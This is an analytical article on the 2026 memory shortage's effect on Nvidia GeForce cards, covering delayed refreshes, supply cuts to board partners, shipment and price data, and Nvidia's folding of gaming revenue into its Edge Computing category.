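The Information published the fullest account of Nvidia's plans on 5 February 2026. It cited "two people with direct knowledge of the matter" for its main claim, that Nvidia would release no new graphics cards for gamers that year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026). Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly won't release new graphics cards this year* (2026) noted that this would be the first such year in three decades. TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) explained that this comparison counts refreshed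 versions of existing cards as new.

Nvidia had planned a 2026 refresh of the RTX 50 family, code-named Kicker, and had finished designing it. Managers "changed plans" in December 2025, according to The Information, as quoted in Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028*. They told employees and suppliers about the delay but gave no new date. One reason was the memory shortage and the need to prioritize memory for AI chips, but there may have been others that the quoted passage does not mention.

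The Information also reported that Nvidia was making fewer of its existing RTX 50 cards. TechRadar quoted the phrase "slashing production", while TrendForce wrote of scaling back. Neither gave a number, and the two descriptions could imply cuts of very different sizes.

An Nvidia spokesperson said, much as the company had in January, that it was still shipping all GeForce products. That contradicts the idea that Nvidia had stopped selling any model, but not the reported delay or lower output, since Nvidia could ship every model in smaller quantities. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* noted that Nvidia had not officially confirmed that it would launch no new gaming GPUs that year.

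The prediction about the refresh has held up so far. *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (Lilly, 2026) reported on 11 November that no refreshed RTX 50 cards had appeared. This makes The Information's account more believable, but it does not show that memory was the reason.

### The RTX 50 Super refresh

Hardware sites generally call the refresh the RTX 50 Super, after the name Nvidia used for its improved RTX 40 cards in 2024. Its main attraction would be more memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can make GDDR7 chips that hold 3 GB instead of 2 GB, so a card with the same number of chips and the same GPU could have 50% more.

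Schräer (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER angeblich zur CES 2027*, listed the rumored models:

| Rumored card | Memory | Current equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5060 Super, or a 12 GB RTX 5060 | 12 GB | 8 GB |
| RTX 5070 Super | 18 GB | 12 GB |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super | 24 GB | 16 GB |
| RTX 5080 Super | 24 GB | 16 GB |

More memory would address one of the most common complaints about the RTX 50 family. Games with large textures can run out of memory on an 8 GB card, which makes them stutter or forces the player to lower the settings. But the shortage gives Nvidia a reason to sell more 8 GB cards instead.

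The price of the new memory chips made the refresh harder to sell. In July, Khan (2026) put the price at $60 to $70 per chip in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs*. Eight chips would cost $480 to $560, about half the list price of an RTX 5080. A 12 GB RTX 5060 would need $240 to $280 of memory, while the existing 8 GB card launched at $299.

*Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) reports that a 3 GB chip cost two to three times as much as a 2 GB one, which would be 33% to 100% more per gigabyte. Based on the two sets of leaked figures, upgrading a card from 16 GB to 24 GB would add roughly $240 to $370 to its cost. Nvidia also needs 3 GB chips for its more expensive workstation cards.

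Rumors about the launch date changed several times during the year. In January, some sites speculated that Nvidia had canceled the refresh. By June, the leaker MEGAsizeGPU was saying that development had resumed, and the Taiwanese site BenchLife expected a launch at CES, the January electronics show in Las Vegas, according to 3DM's *曝RTX 50 SUPER将延期！或转战明年CES 2027* (2026). By July, Super GPUs had reportedly reached board partners. TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* (2026) traced part of that story to VideoCardz, a site specializing in graphics card leaks, which claimed that Nvidia had told one partner it could not release its card.

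In October, Nvidia was rumored to be replacing the 16 GB RTX 5080 with a 24 GB version by January 2027. Within days, Lilly (2026) cast doubt on that date, reporting in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock* that board partners had not received the design materials they needed to develop their own versions. On 11 November, Lilly relayed a further report that Nvidia had dropped the 24 GB card because of the cost of GDDR7 and gone back to the 16 GB model.

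Nvidia never announced any of these cards, so it has nothing to cancel publicly. The delay from 2026 is the best-supported claim, since The Information's sources described it and no refresh had appeared by November. Reports that Nvidia dropped the 24 GB RTX 5080 are only rumors, and they don't establish what will happen to the other Super models.

### The next generation

The Information also reported that the successor to the RTX 50 series, which most sites call the RTX 60, had been delayed. Nvidia had planned to start mass production at the end of 2027. By September 2026, several leakers expected a launch in 2028, according to TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026).

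The memory shortage may have delayed the next GeForce generation by only a few months. Nvidia originally planned to start mass production at the end of 2027, so the cards could hardly have reached shops in quantity before 2028. That schedule already left a gap of about three years between generations, instead of the usual two or so, which would have meant a launch in early 2027. The leaked 2028 launch date therefore does not help much in judging how long Nvidia expects memory to stay scarce.

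### Cuts in deliveries to board partners

Two accounts describe lower supply in the first half of 2026, and they may refer to the same cut. The Information reported reduced production. In November, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* mentioned a rumored cut of 15–20% in Nvidia's deliveries to board partners in January. If the January figure is right, deliveries were already falling when Kress warned investors on 25 February, and her forecast partly described a decision Nvidia had made weeks before.

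The November article said Nvidia had already notified board partners of a new and larger cut, which would give them 20–30% fewer gaming GPUs from November 2026 through January 2027, roughly Nvidia's fourth fiscal quarter.

This news comes from a single post on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for PC hardware distributors. VideoCardz found the post, and many other sites picked it up from there. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, wrote that neither Nvidia nor its partners had confirmed the figures by 1 December and that the post did not name the models affected. The post discussed only China, though TechPowerUp thought Nvidia might apply the same policy elsewhere, as it had before.

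Distributors can know about such a cut because it directly affects their supply. They can also gain from a rumor of scarcity, which encourages shops to order early and accept higher prices. The post is therefore worth taking seriously as a sign of conditions in China, but the percentage is uncertain and is weak evidence about supply in the United States or Europe.

If the January and November cuts both happened and the second came on top of the first, board partners would be getting between 56% and 68% of what they got before January (0.80 × 0.70 and 0.85 × 0.80), assuming nothing else changed in between. Supply in China was already tight in the quarter before November, so the true level there could be lower.

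TechPowerUp saw support for the cut in a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times about long waits for Nvidia's AI products. New orders for the B300, a data center processor, took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, and some RTX PRO cards took even longer. Industry sources expected Nvidia to use the wafers it saved on GeForce for data center chips. The long waits give Nvidia a motive to cut gaming GPUs, but they are not evidence that it did so. The remark about wafers stands out more because most coverage of the shortage mentions only memory.

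Supply at distributors fit the rumor better. Faisal reported that the distributor ChannelGate described MSI's supply in China as nearly exhausted, and that one distributor got only two or three models in its latest shipment. The 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti was the main card still arriving in meaningful numbers. If Nvidia were trying to make as many cards as possible from scarce memory, one would expect that card to last longest. But it could also have been the slowest seller, so this is only weak evidence.

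AMD had reportedly cut GPU deliveries to its Chinese partners by 20–50% since October, also because of memory costs and AI demand. Its current Radeon gaming cards use the older GDDR6 memory. If the report is accurate, the supply problem extends beyond GDDR7, and Nvidia's preference for its own AI products cannot fully explain it.

### The RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 in Nvidia's store

On 10 October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* described a leaked notice from an unnamed factory. According to the notice, Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090s, including the "D" variants for China, and the new top model would be the 24 GB RTX 5080. The leaker hongxing2020 had posted the notice, and another, Zed__Wang, added that Nvidia would use the GB202 chip only in professional and data center cards. Tom's Hardware stressed that the claim was unverified.

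In *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*, Silva repeated the story, citing MEGAsizeGPU. MEGAsizeGPU is another name for Zed__Wang, so the article does not add an independent source.

A week later, Nvidia reportedly denied that it had discontinued the RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. By then the card was missing from Nvidia's store, and several retailers had removed their listings. *Nvidia store quietly pulls the RTX 5080 following RTX 5090 removal* (Liu, 2026) reported on 30 October that Nvidia's store had removed the RTX 5080 too.

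The reports that Nvidia removed the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 from its online store are reliable, since anyone could look at the pages and several outlets described the same thing. 3DM's *英伟达在线商店撤下RTX 5080，美国最低报价逼近2000美元* (2026) reported that the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5070 were also out of stock but still listed. Nvidia had removed the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 even from the menu for filtering cards by model, so it treated its two top cards differently from those that had merely sold out.

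The disappearance of cards from Nvidia's store does not show that Nvidia stopped making them. Nvidia told IGN that the RTX 5080 was still available but that supply was constrained, according to CriticalPixel's *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (2026). Nvidia's store is also only a small outlet for GeForce cards.

The leaked notice now looks less reliable. It said the 24 GB RTX 5080 would replace the 16 GB version, but a month later Nvidia was rumored to have dropped the 24 GB card and kept the 16 GB one. Nvidia may have changed its plans, or the notice may have been wrong from the start.

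If Nvidia did stop making the RTX 5090, buyers of cheaper cards might benefit a little. Each RTX 5090 it didn't build would free sixteen 2 GB memory chips, enough for two RTX 5080s or four 8 GB cards. Nvidia could use the GPU in an RTX PRO 6000, but not those memory chips. People who run AI models on gaming cards would lose the most. TrendForce noted that universities, startups and Chinese state-owned companies had come to rely on Nvidia's latest gaming GPUs for AI work, partly because US export controls limit access to its most advanced AI chips.

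### Older cards

Nvidia could also ease the shortage by selling older GeForce cards that do not need GDDR7. The best-known candidate is the RTX 3060, which went on sale in February 2021. It has 12 GB of GDDR6, and Samsung makes its GPU on an 8-nanometer process, so producing it does not use up the GDDR7 or TSMC wafers needed for RTX 50 cards. It is considerably slower than an RTX 5060 but has 4 GB more memory.

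Santra (2026), in *NVIDIA Delays New Gaming GPU Launch Amid Memory Chip Shortage*, wrote that Nvidia "stated" on 5 January that it planned to revive older GPUs, including the RTX 3060. Santra quoted no statement and named no one at Nvidia, so the plan is better treated as unconfirmed.

The evidence that the card itself came back is firmer. Around the start of June, 3DM reported in a headline that the 12 GB RTX 3060 had arrived in China at 2,199 yuan, a little over $300. In November, manufacturers were reportedly steering distributors toward the RTX 3060 and the even slower RTX 3050 as RTX 50 stock ran low. These reports do not establish whether Samsung had resumed making the GPUs or board partners were using up old ones.

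The relief may not last long in either case, because GDDR6 production is shrinking too.

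## Graphics card prices and shipments after the warning

The industry shipped more desktop graphics cards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although Kress had expected Nvidia's supply to be very tight in those months. Shipments did not fall until the third quarter. Prices had already jumped before her warning. They changed little for most cards from February to July, then rose by about a third in three months.

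### Shipments and market shares

The usual source for shipments is Jon Peddie Research, a California firm that estimates how many desktop graphics cards, known in the trade as add-in boards, the industry ships each quarter. Jon Peddie Research (2025) estimated 12.0 million for the third quarter of 2025. Peddie (2026), the firm's president, reported 11.2 million for the same quarter of 2026 in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*.

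| Calendar quarter | Cards shipped | Change from previous quarter | Nvidia's share | AMD's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 12.0 million | +2.8% | 92% | 7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (revised) | 11.9 million | About −1% | About 90% | 8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.8 million | −0.6% | About 90% | 8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.5 million | About +6% | 90% | About 8% |
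| Third quarter of 2026 | 11.2 million | −9.9% | 89% | 9% |

Intel has nearly all of the rest. The approximate shares come from working backward through the quarterly changes that the firm publishes.

The shipment figures measure deliveries to graphics card manufacturers, not sales to gamers, according to an explanation from the site 3D Center quoted in PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026). Nvidia books its revenue at roughly that point, so stockpiling by the manufacturers also raises the count. The figures exclude gaming laptops and consoles.

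The estimates can also change a lot. Jon Peddie Research originally estimated shipments of 11.48 million cards for the fourth quarter of 2025 (I-Connect007), with shares of 94% for Nvidia and 5% for AMD (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market*, 2026). It later added 400,000 AMD cards, which raised AMD's share to 8%.

The original figure of 5% for AMD's share of the cards had already looked doubtful, because AMD's gaming revenue that quarter was $843 million, more than a fifth of Nvidia's, and its cards are probably cheaper on average. But the comparison is loose, because AMD's gaming revenue includes the chips it makes for Sony's PlayStation and Microsoft's Xbox.

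In December, TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* compared AMD's latest 9% share with the original figure of 5% rather than the revised 8%, and suggested that scarce Nvidia cards explained much of the gain. Measured from the revised figure, AMD gained about one point.

Some of the published growth rates don't match the totals either. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, gave 10% growth for a quarter in which shipments rose from 11.8 million to 12.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* gave 5.9%, which matches those totals. I trust the direction of these changes more than their exact size.

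The industry shipped 24.3 million graphics cards in the first half of 2026, 17% more than in the first half of 2025, and the second quarter was the best since early 2022. First-quarter growth was measured against a weak early 2025, when Nvidia was changing over to the RTX 50 family and the industry shipped only 9.2 million cards. The second quarter had no such weak base, and shipments still rose 6.6% from a year earlier.

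### Prices in shops

The hardware site TechSpot has the most consistent price record. Every few weeks it looks up the cheapest in-stock card of each model in each of ten countries. Its figures therefore show the lowest available price, not the average, and exclude the extreme prices that some sellers ask for scarce cards.

The graphics card prices TechSpot tracked rose about 15% on average between November 2025 and February 2026, before Kress spoke. Part of the increase came from the end of the previous autumn's discounts. The cheapest RTX 5070 in the United States, for example, went from $480 to $550, almost exactly its list price (TechSpot, 2026).

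The size of the increase depended heavily on how much memory a card had. *RTX 5090 and RTX 5070 Ti Prices Surge*, a Windows Report article based on the same data, gave these averages:

- 8 GB GeForce cards rose by 9% to 13%.
- The 12 GB RTX 5070 rose by 14%.
- The three 16 GB models rose by 22% to 25%.
- The 32 GB RTX 5090 rose by 32%.

That is what one would expect if memory was the problem, and it is better evidence on this point than anything Kress said in February. But the cost of memory can't be the whole explanation. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 5080 each need eight 2 GB chips. Applied to their list prices, the increases come to about $92 for the 5060 Ti and $246 for the 5080. If shops had only been passing on the cost of the chips, the two amounts should have been much closer.

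Availability also differed between 8 GB cards and higher-end ones. In early March, Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) found 8 GB cards at close to list price but few RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080 cards at reasonable prices. TweakTown's *Higher-end GPU pain is very real* found only one RTX 5070 Ti for less than $1,000, the list price of the RTX 5080.

The increases then mostly stopped. TechSpot described entry-level prices as stable in April and found in July that they had barely moved. Some models became slightly cheaper during the first half of the year.

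The second jump was larger. TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026), published at the end of August, reported that prices had risen 15% in one month. They rose another 7% in September. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the total increase over three months at 35%, which implies a rise of about 10% in October.

The table shows US prices for four cards.

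| Card | List price | Earlier in 2026 | Latest price | Latest price divided by list price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5050 | $249 | $310 (September) | $420 (October) | 1.7 |
| RTX 5060 | $299 | Near list price (March) | $450 (early November) | 1.5 |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | About $1,400 (February) | About $2,000 (late October) | 2.0 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | About $3,500 (February) | About $6,500 (late November) | 3.3 |

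The RTX 5050 prices come from TechSpot. The February prices come from Notebookcheck (2026), which took them from a survey by the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed. The November price of the RTX 5060 comes from Mears's *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?* (2026). CriticalPixel reported the RTX 5080 price when the card disappeared from Nvidia's store. The last RTX 5090 price comes from TechSpot's buying guide, *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026). Because the methods differ, small differences between rows mean little.

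The RTX 5050 also shows the risk of relying on one country's prices. Its price rose 35% in a month in the United States but only a little in most of the other countries. Across all ten countries, it was 41% above list price, compared with 68% in the United States.

On 31 July, Vecellio del Monego reported in *Grafikkarten-Preise* that the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost €4,250, while the median price of new listings was over €5,000. By mid-September the median had passed €6,000, and some American sellers were asking more than $7,500, according to ComputerBase. TechSpot's price in late November was $1,000 lower than that American price, so a patient buyer probably never had to pay that much.

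### How to tell a supply cut from a fall in demand

A fall in graphics card shipments can come from short supply or weak demand, and prices help show which. Rising prices suggest short supply, because buyers are competing for scarce cards, while falling prices suggest weak demand, because shops are discounting to clear their stock.

Supply and demand can also fall at the same time, leaving the price unchanged. Suppose gamers would buy 100 cards at $500 but only 80 at $600. If supply drops from 100 to 80, the price rises to $600. But if other PC parts also become so expensive that 20 of those gamers give up on upgrading, whatever the card costs, only 80 still want a card at $500, so the price stays at $500.

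The memory shortage can reduce both the supply of graphics cards and the demand for them, because the rest of the PC needs memory too. A gamer who buys a new card may also need more RAM, and Peddie (2026) pointed out in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* that higher RAM prices make such upgrades more expensive. If card prices rise anyway, supply has probably fallen by more than demand.

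"Supply" in this test includes cost, because a board partner that pays more for memory will not sell at the old price even if it can get every chip it wants. The test therefore can't distinguish chips that are unavailable from chips that are available but expensive.

Peddie wrote in November that costs had pushed prices "beyond what many buyers would pay", and he described the result as a demand problem. But if card prices rose because memory prices did, the cause is on the supply side. Buyers who refuse a higher price haven't necessarily changed their minds about what a card is worth.

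### The first half of 2026

Graphics card shipments and prices in the first half of 2026 do not look like the result of a supply cut. Shipments usually stay flat or fall in the first quarter, then fall in the second. In 2026 they were flat in the first quarter and rose in the second, while most prices held steady.

In *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, Peddie blamed high prices and limited memory for the drop. But the first quarter is often weak, so a 0.6% drop is little evidence of a shortage.

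Board partners may have bought extra GPUs early because they expected memory to become scarcer. If so, the shipments overstate what gamers were buying. Gamers may also have bought early. Peddie suggested that people rushed to buy in the second quarter before prices rose further, and he reported a spike in sales of expensive cards.

The ratio of graphics cards to desktop processors supports him. The industry shipped 89 cards for every 100 desktop processors in the second quarter, up from about 75 in the first. Tom's Hardware concluded that most of the cards went to gamers buying from shops, not to PC makers. TechSpot noted that shipments of standalone GPUs rose 12.2% while demand for desktop PCs weakened.

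Kress may still have been right about the first half, because Nvidia could have shipped more cards than a year earlier and fallen short of what its partners ordered. But a severe shortage of most GeForce models should have raised their prices between February and July, and TechSpot found no such increase. The exception was the RTX 5090, whose price in Germany had been climbing since autumn 2025.

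### The third quarter and after

Shipments fell 9.9% in the third quarter while prices rose, which suggests that supply was limited. The drop was unusual because PC makers and shops normally prepare for the holidays in those months. Over the previous ten years, third-quarter shipments had grown by an average of 13.6%.

Peddie subtracts one figure from the other to get a shortfall of 23.5 percentage points. That probably exaggerates the damage, because the second quarter was so strong. Gamers and board partners may have bought cards in spring that they would otherwise have bought in summer. Shipments for the two quarters together came to about 23.7 million cards, almost exactly the same as in those quarters of 2025.

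Demand had probably weakened as well:

- People who had bought early to avoid higher prices no longer needed a card.
- PC makers had rebuilt their stocks in the spring and were keeping further purchases low.
- No new graphics card gave gamers a reason to upgrade.

Peddie mentioned all three, along with tighter GPU supply, without estimating how much each contributed.

Shipments of processors for desktop and laptop PCs fell 6.5% from a year earlier, according to *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026). Graphics card shipments fell 6.6%. For desktops alone, the industry shipped about 64 cards per 100 processors, up from 63 a year before. Graphics card shipments therefore fell roughly in line with PC processor shipments, which makes it hard to blame the whole decline on a shortage of GPUs.

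But prices rose by more than a fifth between July and September, and weak demand alone would have lowered them. Expensive memory better explains both the higher prices and the lower sales, because it made both cards and complete PCs more expensive, and people bought fewer of each.

The leaked prices that Khan and Morales reported imply that a 2 GB chip of GDDR7 cost about $20 to $35 in the summer. To estimate how much of the increase in card prices came from memory, the table compares the total memory cost of three cards at those prices with how far each card's latest price was above its list price.

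| Card | 2 GB chips | Estimated cost of memory | Amount above list price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5060 | 4 | $80–140 | About $150 |
| RTX 5080 | 8 | $160–280 | About $1,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | $320–560 | About $4,500 |

These numbers are rough, and memory became more expensive in the autumn, but the difference between the cards is too large for that to explain. For the RTX 5060, memory could account for most of the amount above list price. Even if memory chip prices had doubled since the summer, the memory in an RTX 5090 would account for only about a quarter of its $4,500 price. The rest must come mainly from scarcity and from buyers willing to pay that much, including people who use the card for AI.

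It seems that buyers of cheap cards mostly faced higher prices, while buyers of the most expensive ones faced a shortage.

The first sign of a change came in late November. Westphal (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* that the card's price in Germany had dropped from more than €8,000 to less than €7,200. The RTX 5080, RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 5060 had also become a little cheaper, though the RTX 5070 and RTX 5070 Ti had not.

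WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) and other sites had just reported a 20–30% cut in deliveries, so increased supply seems an unlikely explanation for the lower prices. Westphal suspected that nobody was willing to pay the extreme prices any more. If so, demand was now falling faster than supply, and Nvidia has since mentioned weaker consumer demand. The lower prices could also have been ordinary Black Friday discounts, since his article appeared three days after Black Friday. Shipment figures for the fourth quarter, which would help to settle this, are not due until 2027.

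In September, Jon Peddie Research expected graphics card shipments to shrink by 2.5% a year until 2030. By the end of November, after the third quarter had changed its view, it was forecasting a drop from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028, or 9.1% a year. A forecast that changes this much in under three months is not a firm guide to 2028.

### Radeon and Arc cards as a comparison

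AMD's Radeon cards and Intel's Arc cards depend on the same memory makers as Nvidia's GeForce cards. If GeForce cards alone had become scarce, their prices should have risen much more than Radeon and Arc prices, and Nvidia should have lost a good deal of market share.

Prices partly fit that description. The table uses Windows Report's averages for November 2025 to February 2026 and pairs cards with the same amount of memory.

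| Memory | GeForce card | Price change | Radeon card | Price change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GB | RTX 5060 Ti (8 GB) | +11.0% | RX 9060 XT (8 GB) | +12.5% |
| 16 GB | RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | +21.5% | RX 9060 XT (16 GB) | +14.5% |
| 16 GB | RTX 5070 Ti | +25.0% | RX 9070 XT | +7.5% |

Among 8 GB cards, the Radeon card's price rose slightly more than GeForce prices, so there was no significant problem specific to Nvidia. Among 16 GB cards, GeForce prices rose 7 to 18 percentage points more than Radeon prices. The 16 GB GeForce cards use GDDR7 memory and the Radeon cards use GDDR6, so the gap may reflect a worse shortage of GDDR7. It is also consistent with the idea that Nvidia was putting its GDDR7 into 8 GB cards and workstation products. The prices of Intel's two cards rose by 4% and 11%.

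The gap narrowed later in the year. In August TechSpot found that GeForce prices were still rising faster than Radeon prices. By October Radeon prices were rising faster, although the RX 9070 series was less affected and Radeon cards were still much better value. The shift may have happened because GDDR6 was becoming scarce too.

Market shares show even less sign of a problem specific to Nvidia. Its shipments fell from about 11.2 million cards in the second quarter of 2026 to about 10.0 million in the third, but its share fell by only 0.7 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 80,000 cards. The rest of the drop, more than a million cards, matched the decline in the overall market.

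AMD did not pick up many of the buyers Nvidia lost. It shipped about a million cards in each of the two quarters, so its share rose mainly because Nvidia's shipments shrank. Gamers may have preferred to wait, or AMD may have had no more cards to sell. TechSpot reported in August that supplies of Intel's newest cards were getting worse, and AMD's reported cuts in China began in October. If all three companies were short of parts, a stable market share is a poor measure of Nvidia's shortage.

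Most of the pressure on GeForce in the second half of 2026 therefore seems to have come from the memory market that all three companies share. Nvidia's own decisions probably mattered most for cards with 16 GB or more, where GeForce prices diverged most from Radeon's early in the year, and for the RTX 5090, which has no Radeon equivalent.

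## What Nvidia reported about gaming in later quarters

Nvidia never published a gaming figure for the quarter it had warned about. On 20 May 2026, when it reported its results for the three months to 26 April, it merged gaming into a new category, Edge Computing. Revenue in that category has risen every quarter since, but the category also includes workstations, cars and robots, so gaming revenue could have fallen even as the total grew.

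### The move to Edge Computing

Until May, Nvidia divided its revenue among data centers, gaming, professional visualization, automotive products and a small remainder. It now reports only two markets, Data Center and Edge Computing. In its May press release, Nvidia listed PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and mobile network base stations under Edge Computing.

Nvidia said it made the change because the new framework "better reflects its current and future growth drivers". On that day's call, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what was behind the change. Huang answered that Nvidia wanted investors to understand its business better, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). He talked mostly about the variety of AI customers and AI running in cars, robots, factories and phone networks. He said that computing in the past was largely personal computing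 and that the future would be "personal AI".

Wccftech complained that there was now no way to tell how much Nvidia earned from RTX graphics cards or console chips, and noted that AMD still reports its gaming revenue, but added that the change shouldn't be a major deal. Nvidia's old gaming figure combined cards and console chips, as AMD's does, but it showed the size of Nvidia's gaming business each quarter. Nvidia has not replaced it with another figure.

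Nvidia also changed the subdivisions of its data center business, but in May it still gave revenue under the old ones, $60.4 billion for computing and $14.8 billion for networking, and Kress offered these numbers to analysts for their financial models. She gave no such figure for gaming. Nvidia also posted nine quarters of revenue under the new categories. Outsiders can separate out gaming revenue for the first eight, because Nvidia had published the old categories through January, but not for the ninth, which is the quarter Kress had singled out in her warning.

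Gaming made up only 5.5% of revenue in the January quarter, so Nvidia may have decided it was too small to report separately. The change also meant that Nvidia did not have to publish any drop in gaming revenue in the April quarter.

### From short supply to weaker demand

In February, Kress had described strong demand and too little supply, but three months later the problem was weaker consumer demand. In its written commentary for the April quarter, Nvidia attributed Edge Computing's growth to "robust Blackwell workstation demand". It said slower consumer PC demand had partly offset this growth, because of high prices for memory and for complete PCs, including laptops. Kress said on the call that consumer demand "fell modestly" for the same reason.

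Nvidia did not repeat its warning about gaming supply in either place. Kress said the company was "not immune to supply challenges", but she was talking about its purchase commitments as a whole. For the next quarter, she said only that she expected growth to come mainly from data centers.

The two explanations are compatible, because one memory shortage can first limit supply and then reduce demand. Suppose graphics card makers and PC makers want 100 GPUs a week, but Nvidia can get enough memory for only 90. Supply then limits its sales to 90. The shortage also makes RAM, solid-state drives and finished PCs more expensive, though the increases take a few months to reach shops. If some gamers then put off buying a new PC and orders drop to 85, Nvidia has more supply than it needs, and its sales fall again because of lower demand. PC makers probably react to expensive memory sooner than gamers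 do, because they plan their production months ahead.

Shop prices held steady between February and July, which fits Nvidia's May account better than its February supply warning. Nvidia's admission that demand had weakened is also fairly believable because companies prefer to blame supply, although Nvidia attributed the weaker demand to memory prices.

Kress did not say how far demand had fallen or since when. In its written commentary, Nvidia used the same sentence to explain growth from the previous quarter and from a year earlier. The description of consumer PC sales as partly offsetting that growth suggests that they fell by both measures, but "slower" could also mean that they only grew less than the rest.

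### An estimate for the April quarter

Nvidia's older figures allow a rough estimate of the missing number. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars, and "everything else" covers workstation, automotive and other products.

| Quarter ending | Edge Computing | Gaming | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 April 2025 | 4,950 | 3,763 | 1,187 |
| 25 January 2026 | 5,813 | 3,727 | 2,086 |
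| 26 April 2026 | 6,369 | Not published | Not published |

Edge Computing revenue grew by $556 million, or 10%, between January and April 2026. If gaming revenue had stayed the same, revenue from the other Edge Computing products would have grown by the full $556 million, or 27%. Gaming revenue therefore fell only if revenue from the other products grew by more than 27%.

Edge Computing revenue grew 29% from a year earlier. For gaming to have matched its year-earlier revenue of $3,763 million, Edge Computing's other products would have had to bring in $2,606 million, more than twice as much as in April 2025. They had already made most of that gain by January and needed only another 25% to reach $2,606 million. The two tests give almost the same result because gaming revenue was almost the same in both earlier quarters.

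Growth of 25–27% in three months was quite possible. Workstation products were the largest part of everything else, and Nvidia reported that their revenue had risen 26% in the October quarter, to $760 million, and 74% in the January quarter, to $1,321 million. Automotive revenue had grown by only 1% in the October quarter. The next table shows what workstation revenue must have been for different changes in gaming, if automotive and other products stayed at their January total of $765 million.

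| Change in gaming revenue since January | Gaming ($ million) | Workstation products ($ million) | Workstation growth since January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +5% | 3,913 | 1,691 | +28% |
| 0% | 3,727 | 1,877 | +42% |
| −5% | 3,541 | 2,063 | +56% |
| −10% | 3,354 | 2,250 | +70% |
| −20% | 2,982 | 2,622 | +98% |

If gaming revenue moved with consumer demand, Kress's remark rules out the first row and makes the last one unlikely, because few people would call a 20% drop modest. That leaves revenue of roughly $3.4–3.7 billion, down up to 10% from the January quarter and 1–11% from a year earlier.

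The estimate could be wrong if gaming revenue did not track consumer demand. If partners stocked up early, their orders would have kept Nvidia's revenue high while gamers bought less. Gaming revenue also includes console chips, which are not part of consumer PC demand.

A fall of this size from January to April would not be unusual. Nvidia reported gaming revenue of $3.8 billion for the April 2025 quarter, up 42% from a year earlier, which implies about $2.65 billion for the April 2024 quarter. That was 8% less than in the January 2024 quarter, and there was no memory shortage to explain the fall. Comparing with the April 2025 quarter avoids the seasonal problem, but the RTX 50 launch had lifted revenue in that quarter.

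Graphics card shipments can't stand in for the missing gaming revenue figure. Jon Peddie Research estimated that the industry shipped 28% more desktop cards in the first calendar quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If Nvidia's gaming revenue had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $4.8 billion, and the other revenue in the same category would have fallen by about a quarter since January. But Nvidia reported strong demand for workstations in that period, so gaming revenue must have grown much more slowly than card shipments. Weak laptop sales, fewer console chips or a shift to cheaper cards may explain the difference.

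While discussing Edge Computing, Kress also said that "physical AI", meaning products for robots and self-driving vehicles, had brought in more than $9 billion over the previous twelve months. Nvidia's automotive revenue was only $2.3 billion in all of fiscal 2026, so most of the $9 billion probably came from data center equipment, such as the computers carmakers use to train their driving software. Subtracting a quarter of the $9 billion from Edge Computing's quarterly revenue would therefore underestimate gaming revenue by a wide margin.

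### Whether the Graphics segment helps

Nvidia still publishes revenue for its Graphics segment, which seems to offer a way around the new reporting. Graphics revenue was $7,065 million in the April quarter, up 9% from the January quarter and 58% from a year earlier.

Unfortunately, Graphics and Edge Computing both include GeForce cards and workstation cards. Subtracting one total from the other removes both products and leaves only the revenue that the two categories do not share:

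Graphics − Edge Computing = graphics products that Nvidia counts as data center sales − most automotive revenue

The difference was $663 million in January and $696 million in April. It would be the same if gaming revenue had risen and workstation revenue had fallen by the same amount, or vice versa.

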